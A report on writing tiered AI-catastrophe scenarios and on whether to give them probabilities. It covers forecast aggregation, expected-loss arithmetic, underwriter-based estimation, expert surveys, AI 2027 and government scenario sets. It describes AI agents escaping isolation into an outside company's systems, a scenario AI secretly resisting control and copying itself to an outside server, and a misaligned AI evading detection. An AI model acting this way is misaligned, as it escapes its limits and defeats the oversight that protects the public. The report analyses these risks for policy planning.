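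The method of combining companies' estimates would matter a great deal. Suppose three companies put their chances of reaching a certain tier by the end of 2027 at 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 30%, which describes a typical company. A government preparing for the first dangerous model needs the chance that at least one company will get there. If the three outcomes were independent, this would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), or about 66%. If the companies' progress were so closely linked that the other two could succeed only when the one with the 40% chance did, it would be 40%. The average is too low in either case. The companies use similar methods and hardware, so the true figure may lie between 40% and 66%.

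Combining forecasts also requires a shared definition. OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "severe scale" describe different things, so an average of their dates would be meaningless. The companies would have to agree on a common test, even if they kept their own tiers for other purposes. They would also have to protect commercial secrets, since an estimated date for a new ability could reveal when a company plans to finish its next model. An independent body could collect the estimates in confidence and publish only the combined result and the range, so that one company's early date would still show.

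The taskforce met again on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions no decision about combined forecasts at that meeting. Participants discussed how evidence from the everyday use of models could improve risk assessments. They also discussed "marginal-risk clauses", which apply when a company considers changing its safety approach because competitors are releasing more capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards.

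These clauses make the industry forecast more important. If a company might relax its safeguards when a competitor releases an unsafe model, the timing depends partly on the competitor's progress. A scenario that counts time from a capability threshold should therefore specify which company's model must reach the threshold, and whether the safeguards it assumes would still be in place if another company reached it first.

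The AI Office has also begun to track the pace of AI progress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office presented the AI Act's Advisory Forum with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Officials could check the companies' dates against regular reviews like this one if the reviews use the same measures each time.

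## Should each tier carry a probability?

A planner can describe a tier's harm, assumptions and time frame without saying how likely it is. Kahn saw no need for probabilities in his scenarios, and CFG left them out of its five scenarios. But a government that has to divide one budget between hospitals, banks and power grids will weigh the tiers against each other, with or without stated probabilities. Supporters of probabilities want it to do so openly, with numbers that others can check. Opponents reply that a number for an event that has never happened looks much more exact than it is.

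### The dispute over emission scenarios

Climate scientists argued in 2001 about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The writers used six computer models and many different assumptions, and they declined to call any scenario more likely than another. They thought the full range best described the uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty came from things they had left out because they didn't know enough, and they considered this part impossible to quantify even in principle.

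Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, disagreed. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. IPCC (2007) summarises his side's reasoning that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably make up their own, without the techniques that help experts control known biases.

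Something similar happened among climate modellers who wanted to know the probability of each amount of warming. They needed a weight for each emission scenario, but the IPCC had given none. They therefore treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, which is a strong claim about the future that the scenario writers had never made.

Two months after Schneider's article, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the 40 scenarios, later made a fuller case with three other researchers in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004).

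Lempert and colleagues accept that probabilities work well for many problems, but argue that "predict-then-act" analysis can mislead people under deep uncertainty. In this approach, analysts estimate how likely each future is, then choose the policy with the best expected result. A government may then prepare too narrowly for the futures its experts favour. Officials tend to believe the experts whose numbers suit their own values and priorities. People also easily mistake a number for a fact. A minister may read "1%" as a measurement when an analyst wrote it as shorthand for several colleagues' guesses.

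In their alternative, analysts start with the policies. They test each one against many possible futures, find those in which it does badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against them. They consider probabilities last, working out how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to become the better choice. Lempert and colleagues admit that this method is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because the analysts choose which models, futures and policies to test. They also think the usual method is probably more useful where science can define the limits of a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge.

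Climate researchers are more willing to use probabilities for physical quantities than for human behaviour. They can estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide by comparing models with temperature records. Future emissions depend on what people decide, and the past is a weaker guide to that. AI scenarios also combine measurable quantities with human decisions. A developer can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack, but there is no similar test of how many groups will want to attack a power grid in 2030.

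Giving probabilities to human decisions also creates a practical problem, because people can act on the estimate. If a government reads that a disaster has a 10% chance and pays for better defences, the chance falls. The 10% could still have been a sound estimate of the risk without those defences, but only if its writers had specified that condition. Anyone who gives a tier a probability therefore needs to state which policies it assumes.

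Neither side clearly won this debate. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked experts to judge emission scenarios and concluded, in the words of their title, that "Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely". This supports Schneider's view that experts can say something about likelihood. It doesn't show that the experts' probabilities were right, since experts can share a mistaken view of the next 80 years.

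### What a single number hides

In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) use an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg to ask whether a probability can express all of an expert's uncertainty. Urn A contains five red balls and five blue ones, while urn B contains ten balls in an unknown mixture of red and blue. A sensible person might put the chance of drawing a red ball at 50% for both urns, despite knowing much more about urn A.

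Most probabilities for AI catastrophes are like the 50% for urn B, whose mix of balls is unknown. Ten red draws from urn B, with each ball returned, would suggest that it is mostly red. Ten draws from urn A should not change anyone's opinion of its contents, because the mix is already known. Similarly, if two tiers both carry a probability of 1%, but one rests on long records of power cuts and the other on three people's intuition, a planner should expect to revise the second much more.

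This is a good reason to give a range and describe the evidence, but a weaker reason to leave out the probability, because words hide even more than numbers do. In the IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, contributors to its 2001 assessment argued that policymakers need expert judgement when they have to decide, even if much of it is subjective, and that the experts should explain openly how they reached it.

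### A worked set: AI agents and essential services

Words did little to settle a recent argument about AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" in a reply quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster*, which relays reporting by Axios. According to the same article, many insiders at AI companies expect a catastrophic event within six to twelve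 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water.

Amodei and Notch may disagree less than it seems. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance could reasonably call it far-fetched and still want a government to prepare for it. If both men gave a probability, a time frame and an amount of damage, readers could tell whether they disagreed about likelihood or only about tone.

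The set below does this for a wide outage of essential services caused by AI agents. All its numbers are invented. The last column gives the **exceedance probability**, the probability that harm reaches or passes a given level within a given period.

| Tier | Scenario | One of its assumptions | Window | Loss, at least | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents shut down a large payment network in one country | The agents can get outside the system where their developer runs them | Begins in 2027–2031; unfolds over days | $1 billion | 10% |
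| 2 | The outage spreads to banks and internet services in several countries | Many companies depend on the same few suppliers | Begins in 2027–2031; unfolds over weeks | $100 billion | 1% |
| 3 | Power and water fail on several continents | Operators cannot remove the agents or restart services by hand | Begins in 2027–2031; unfolds over months | $10 trillion | 0.1% |

All three tiers have the same five-year window, so the planner can compare their probabilities directly.

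The Hugging Face incident is evidence for the assumption in tier 1, because those agents reached an outside company's systems. It is much weaker evidence about tiers 2 and 3, which depend on how banks, power companies and water suppliers are connected. Amodei's "hundreds of billions" would fall in tier 2.

### Calculating the expected loss

The 10% for tier 1 includes the worse outcomes, because any outage that costs $100 billion has also cost at least $1 billion. To avoid counting the worst outages three times, the planner subtracts each probability from the one above it in the table:

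| Loss | Probability | Loss used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $100 billion | 10% − 1% = 9% | $1 billion | $0.09 billion |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1% − 0.1% = 0.9% | $100 billion | $0.90 billion |
| $10 trillion or more | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10.00 billion |

The expected loss over the five years is about $11 billion, and 91% of it comes from the top tier. The $11 billion is a minimum because the calculation uses the lowest cost in each tier. If a typical outage in the first row cost $10 billion and one in the second cost $1 trillion, the total would be about $20 billion.

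The planner can also read the table as a series of steps. A **conditional probability** is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Here, an outage that reaches tier 1 has a 10% chance of reaching tier 2, and one that reaches tier 2 has a 10% chance of reaching tier 3. If power and water companies practise running their systems by hand, and this cuts the last conditional probability from 10% to 1%, the chance of tier 3 falls to 0.01% and its contribution to the expected loss falls to $1 billion. Tier 2's contribution rises slightly, to $0.99 billion, because more outages now stop there. The total expected loss falls by about four-fifths, to about $2 billion, even though the measure does nothing to prevent the original outage.

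If the conditional probabilities stayed the same, cutting the first probability from 10% to 1% would make every tier ten times less likely and reduce the expected loss even further, to about $1.1 billion. Whether that is the better investment depends on the cost. Practising manual operation may be much cheaper than making sure that no developer anywhere loses control of its agents.

The same arithmetic supports the sceptics. Nobody has any data on tier 3, yet it determines almost the whole result. If its probability were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, with the other two exceedance probabilities unchanged, the expected loss would be about $51 billion. Two careful experts could easily differ by that much. A planner who reports "$11 billion" without this range gives a false impression of precision, and readers can't tell that the total depends on one guess.

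### Why a scenario is less likely than its tier

A story with many assumptions is less probable than it may seem. Suppose the tier 3 story depends on five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the story is about twice as likely to fail as to hold. With ten such assumptions, the chance would be about 11%.

Assumptions are rarely independent. If agents can evade one company's security, they can probably evade another's. Suppose the first of five assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, and each of the other four has a 95% chance once the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then about 65%. An assessor should therefore estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold, rather than multiply five separate estimates.

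A tier can be more probable than the story written to illustrate it. Power and water could fail on several continents by many routes, including some that nobody has described. If the story has a 0.02% chance and the tier has a 0.1% chance, four-fifths of the tier's probability comes from other routes. The exceedance probability should cover every route, so adding up only the scenarios that writers have thought of will understate it. Giving the tier's full probability to a single story will make that story look too likely.

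### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assign probabilities to AI catastrophes that have never happened. One group writes the scenarios, then a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack of a specified place, time and size. The insurers have never seen such an attack, but they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby, so they can estimate the cost. Carpenter and colleagues want dedicated teams to do this repeatedly for AI.

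They divide catastrophes into three classes. **Observed** events have already happened. **Imagined** events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for an underwriter to assess. The third class contains events that nobody has thought of, which they label with a Latin phrase meaning "God alone knows". Writing a scenario moves an event from the third class to the second. If the event later happens, it moves to the first. They assume that nobody forgets an event once someone has observed or described it.

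Carpenter and colleagues treat a scenario as a chain of events, specifying the people, AI systems and natural forces involved, what each does, and the circumstances. In one example, a person makes a weapon with an AI model's help and then uses it in a city. They also recommend including a turning point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In this example, the developer might notice the person's requests and alert the police. A government can then see where to intervene, and the underwriters can estimate how much the intervention would save.

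The work proceeds in rounds:

1. An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a scenario.
2. The underwriters estimate its probability over a stated period and the loss if it happens.
3. They also update their estimates for any real events that have occurred in the meantime.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events, publishes them with the scenario, and starts again.

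### The loss process

Carpenter and colleagues represent risk with a formula that insurers use for rare, large losses:

position at time t = steady trend + everyday fluctuations − sum of sudden losses

They focus on the sudden losses. Each kind of catastrophe occurs at an average rate of λ per year and costs an average of ξ, so its expected loss per year is λ × ξ. A catastrophe with a rate of 1% a year and an average cost of $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

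The average yearly loss is a poor guide to the loss in any given year. If σ² is the variance of the individual losses, the variance of the yearly total is λ(σ² + ξ²). When every catastrophe costs $100 billion, σ² is zero and the standard deviation of the yearly loss is $10 billion, ten times the average. An insurer that set aside $1 billion a year would have no losses to cover in almost every year, but would fall far short of the $100 billion it needed when a catastrophe happened.

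For observed events, an analyst can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. Imagined events have no such data, so the analyst has to use the underwriters' judgements instead.

### What the mathematics shows

Carpenter and colleagues derived their results from the model and did not run a trial. Their first result is that an analyst who does no organised speculation, but still notices a share π of the imagined risk, underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ compared with the full process. For the $100 billion catastrophe above, an analyst who noticed 30% of the risk would give an estimate $0.7 billion a year too low.

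Much of this result follows from how Carpenter and colleagues set up the comparison. Their formula measures the analyst's distance from the underwriters' estimate, not from the true risk. They assume that the analyst can't estimate imagined risks better than the underwriters can, and that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters instead tended to double every loss, the process could move the estimate away from the truth, and any distance from the underwriters' estimate would still be counted as the analyst's error. So the result gives a reason to think about disasters that haven't happened yet, but no evidence that underwriters can put accurate numbers on them.

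The second result is that organised speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts start noticing the same risks on their own. This is plausible, but one detail seems wrong. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that speculation is more valuable when the other analysts notice less to begin with. But in their formula for how those analysts improve, a higher starting value makes them notice less in every round, which implies the opposite. Correcting the formula would probably restore the conclusion.

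Carpenter and colleagues' argument for separating scenario writers from underwriters is the most useful part for people writing tiered scenarios. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe it, but an underwriter who had no part in writing it can answer that it is practically impossible. In the model, this separation reduces exaggeration if underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets bigger. Carpenter and colleagues assume this but do not demonstrate it. The assumption could easily be false for AI, because underwriters have long records of small computer failures and none of worldwide ones. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case in which underwriters are too anxious. One inflated estimate could then push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system.

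They also derive a rule for when to stop commissioning scenarios. The agency should commission another one as long as the expected benefit, in better estimates and new ideas for prevention, is greater than the cost of writing and assessing it. This rule is hard to apply in practice because the benefit depends on a scenario that nobody has thought of yet.

### Where the model could fail

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive at random and that one does not make the next more likely. But real attacks may come in clusters after criminals discover a new software flaw, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks. Carpenter and colleagues say that they could adapt the model to this, and that speculation would still be worthwhile. The problem is serious for the outage example, because an outage goes from tier 1 to tier 3 by spreading from one service to another. If the agency treated the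 failures of payments, banks and power as three unrelated risks and added up their expected losses, it would get the average total loss right but badly underestimate the chance of losing all three at once.

Publishing the scenarios is also risky. Attackers could copy them, and a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might avoid the actions that people had described and were ready to detect. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would make it harder for other experts to check them.

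Scenario writers may also favour dramatic stories or risks from the fields they know best. A varied team can reduce this bias but can't measure what remains in the third class, so the final estimate leaves out whatever nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through a long list of disasters may become overconfident and underestimate the rest.

### What 272 experts estimated

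Another way to put probabilities on AI catastrophes is to ask AI experts instead of underwriters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed the 24 kinds of risk mentioned earlier. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

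For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

They did this for two cases. In the "business as usual" case, companies and governments kept their existing practices and added no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" case, companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks with the highest expected severity.

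| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

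These numbers are very high, and the researchers warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Because the questions required technical knowledge, the researchers chose experts who specialise in AI risk, and these experts may be more worried than others in AI. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, and does not mean that the true risk probably lies in that range.

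The experts' probabilities are hard to use in a tiered set because the definition of a catastrophe covers harms of very different sizes. At $10 million per death, the value that Wisakanto and colleagues use for most of their levels, a million deaths would count as $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. In the outage example, tier 2 starts at $100 billion and tier 3 at $10 trillion. An expert who gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe might have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack, a terrible epidemic, or both. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

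Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake. If 18 of them each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they could occur only together, it would be 10%. The experts did not estimate this combined probability, and the researchers expect the risks to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows.

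Asking for a probability in each of the two cases is useful because it makes the assumed policies visible. But the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert might have imagined voluntary tests and another strict licensing. A government therefore can't use the fall from 21.0% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks to choose safeguards. A planner could use the same method but name the measure, as in "the chance of tier 3 if every large power company can restart by hand".

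### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Asking people with a better forecasting record does not remove the difficulty. Katzke's example of experts and superforecasters failing to agree about AI came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. The superforecasters' median was well below 1%.

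Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have since proved inaccurate. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests, superforecasters by more.

These mistakes weaken the case for relying on the superforecasters' lower estimate, because people who expect slow AI progress tend to expect less danger from it. But they don't show that the experts' 3% was right. A person can predict test scores well and still misjudge whether a very capable AI would kill everyone. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts before 2100, or at all if extinction happens. The tournament is now best treated as a record of opinion in 2022, before the release of GPT-4.

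The Delphi study cites tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, far below its own panel's estimates. But the tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold. Part of the gap therefore comes from the different thresholds, but the published figures do not show how much.

### How to write the number down

A planner who decides to give probabilities should attach them to the tiers and not to the individual stories, and should state the window and the policies they assume. Each should be a range, with the names or professions of the people who supplied it and a note on what evidence they had. For the outage set, the entry for tier 3 might read:

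> Six assessors (three power engineers and three security specialists) estimate the probability at 0.01% to 0.5% by the end of 2031, if governments add no new requirements. There are no past cases. The assessors disagree mainly about whether operators could restart services by hand.

With the other two tiers unchanged, this range gives an expected loss of between $2 billion and $51 billion. Reporting such a wide range is embarrassing, but it is more honest than reporting $11 billion, and a government can use the last sentence to decide what to investigate. Socolow (2011), who advised policymakers on climate, similarly asked the IPCC for vivid descriptions of worlds in which the high-consequence outcomes had happened and an open account of where the experts disagreed.

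Sometimes assessors cannot defend even a wide range of probabilities. Smith and Stern (2011) point out that without usable probabilities, nobody can calculate which policy has the best expected result, but governments can still act rationally on what they know about the risks. One way is to calculate a break-even probability, which is close to what Lempert and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the programme of manual restarts costs $1 billion and cuts the chance that a tier 2 outage becomes tier 3 from 10% to 1%. Reaching tier 3 would add $9.9 trillion in losses, so cutting the chance by 9 percentage points would save an average of $891 billion per tier 2 outage. The programme is therefore worth its price if the chance of reaching tier 2 within the five years is above about 0.11%, or 1 in 900. An expert who puts that chance at 1% and one who puts it at 0.2% should both support the programme,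 provided they agree on how well it would work.

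## How do tiered scenarios compare with other forecasting and scenario formats?

A tiered set of scenarios for how AI might cause a catastrophe by 2030 describes several disasters, ordered by harm, and lists what each would require. Other formats address the same question with a dated story, a group of contrasting worlds, a probability, a diagram of causes, or a test of how well hospitals and banks would cope. Most of these other formats leave out something a planner needs, and some go out of date much faster than others.

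### One story with dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese competitor tries to catch up. According to Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, human researchers in the story stop contributing by June 2027, and by September AI does all AI research, with progress 50 times faster than before. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

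The writers worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They added the more hopeful ending later, starting from roughly the same premises. More than 100 people gave feedback.

Scenario writers usually deny that they are making predictions, but these writers aimed for predictive accuracy. They still didn't expect everything in the story to happen on the dates given. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, can still think that general intelligence will probably arrive after 2030.

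In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. Critics can also answer a detailed story point by point. One reader who thought AI 2027 was "way off" published *My AI Predictions for 2027*, in which he predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving at the end of that year. He also predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen, which will be much harder to judge.

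### Grading the story

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. For each numerical prediction, the graders estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, they estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The story's accuracy varied a lot. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the story, and OpenAI's was the same in October.

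The 65% also depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which the graders considered less informative than what AI can do with it. They therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The graders' choice is reasonable, but it affects the dates. The story's rapid take-off begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 84% after 25 months, in May 2027. The graders also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that included they estimate that the take-off would start between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

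Even a numerical prediction can be ambiguous. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve. The two figures differ because the published curve contained an error. Averages can also mislead readers. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic put AI companies' revenue at 80% of the prediction. Someone who appears to be one of the graders replied that the 80% figure combined revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with valuation, which was behind.

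In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters graded their own work and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these can't be graded yet. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

Even a good score for the 2025 predictions would be weak evidence for the deadly ending, because the writers based the 2025 and 2026 parts mainly on existing trends. After that, the story depends on how much AI accelerates its own development, which they consider much less predictable. They thought the changes they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

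The story does help measure progress. The graders recommend writing a detailed path, waiting, comparing the pace of real events with it, and adjusting the forecast to match. This takes less work than writing a new story every year, but the old dates remain in circulation. In November 2025, the project added a note to the story explaining that it did not know exactly when general intelligence would arrive. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

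### Several worlds without odds

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five worlds and deliberately gives no likelihoods. It scores each world from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI capability, how widely available the best models are, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It assumes that the UK government takes no new action in any of the worlds, so that officials can test policies against them.

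| World | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, and defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | AI progress slows, but freely available models help attackers more than defenders |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and countries share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies dominate, and many office workers lose their jobs |
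| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly resists human control |

Take-Off comes closest to an AI catastrophe. In this scenario, the leading AI system controls critical services, and a leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The worst harm, including a possible threat to human existence, appears only in a short outlook to 2040. The scenario therefore describes a world in which a catastrophe could happen, but gives emergency planners no disaster or death toll to work with.

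The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios are more helpful for understanding what makes AI dangerous. Both have the lowest score for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. A planner who considered only capability would treat them as equally safe.

The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. Leaving its scenarios unranked by likelihood avoids false precision and lets officials discuss what they would do in each without first agreeing how likely it is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) takes the same approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, where Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities.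 The scenarios cover what AI could do but not how much harm it would cause, so a planner would have to add the catastrophic outcomes.

Scenario writers still make judgements about likelihood when they choose which futures to include. Hobbs and colleagues include one in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. In the British set, even systems with the lowest capability score are substantially more capable than those of 2026. An official who used only the British set would not test a policy against a complete stall in AI progress, and might not realise that someone had decided to leave it out.

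Events can hardly prove a set of scenarios like this wrong, especially as the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, but the set can become outdated. The office developed its first version in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later after rewriting every scenario. The February 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues uses evidence up to October 2025.

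### Starting with the most challenging cases

A Canadian set gives more attention to disaster. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025. They combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They chose five, mainly for extreme and neglected risks:

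- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but criminals and terrorists misuse it.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI falls short of general intelligence, and people gradually hand over their decisions to it.
- **Hypercompetition:** rival powers each control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, and may go to war.
- **Hyperpower:** one group controls the only superintelligence and could impose a global tyranny.
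- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control a superintelligence, and it threatens human existence.

The list resembles a tiered set and gives written assumptions and policy responses for each scenario. But it orders the scenarios by AI capability and control, with no cut-offs for harm. An AI-assisted epidemic in AI Stall, for example, could kill more people than a short war in Hypercompetition.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to start immediately on the most challenging scenarios. They argue that even a 5% chance of general intelligence or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, because the consequences would be so great. This is a good reason to make a plan, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on it. A government that followed the advice too literally could also neglect misuse that requires almost no further progress in AI,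 which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in their AI Stall scenario.

They think a superintelligence is highly unlikely to be controlled, at least if it arrives soon. They included the two scenarios with a controlled superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control. Wack's team wrote the "three miracles" scenario for a similar purpose, to show managers how much they were taking for granted in their plans.

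### Questions with scored answers

Forecasters answer a forecasting question by estimating the probability of an event that people can later check. An example is "Will an incident caused mainly by AI kill at least 10,000 people before 1 January 2031, according to a United Nations agency?" A forecaster might answer 2%. The question specifies the severity and the date, but forecasters don't have to state their assumptions unless asked.

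The main attraction of forecasting questions is that people can check who was accurate once the outcomes are known. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5% and another at 0.5%. If no disaster happens, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.000025. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does slightly better, even if 5% was the right estimate. Asking more questions helps only slowly. With 20 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 5%, there is still a 36% chance that none of the events happens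 and the worse forecaster gets the better score.

Forecasters can instead build a record on events that occur more often, such as new test scores, but accuracy on those events may not indicate accuracy on catastrophes. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Whether the respondents seem to have been too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI therefore depends on which measure is used.

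Even people who agree about future test scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster improvement on tests. But someone can expect rapid improvement on tests and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they don't think the tests measure what matters. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland's views and those of the company Mechanize, but scoring both sides on test results would not settle the disagreement.

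Forecasters can update a probability in minutes, so questions are easy to keep current. Writing questions that will still make sense when they close is harder. In the example, someone would have to decide whether AI was the main cause of the deaths, and investigators could disagree about that for years.

### Causes in a diagram

A fault tree starts with a disaster at the top and branches down into its causes. Engineers use fault trees to analyse accidents at nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate humanity. In their tree, six conditions must all hold:

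1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI that starts this process.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Preventing any one of the six would prevent this kind of catastrophe. The tree also shows where measures such as review boards for risky research could help. Barrett and Baum think it can help explain the risk and guide action even without numbers. They gave no probabilities or dates because many of the values were too uncertain, and they deliberately left "major global catastrophe" undefined. Analysts who had probabilities could multiply them, as they would for the assumptions in a tier's story.

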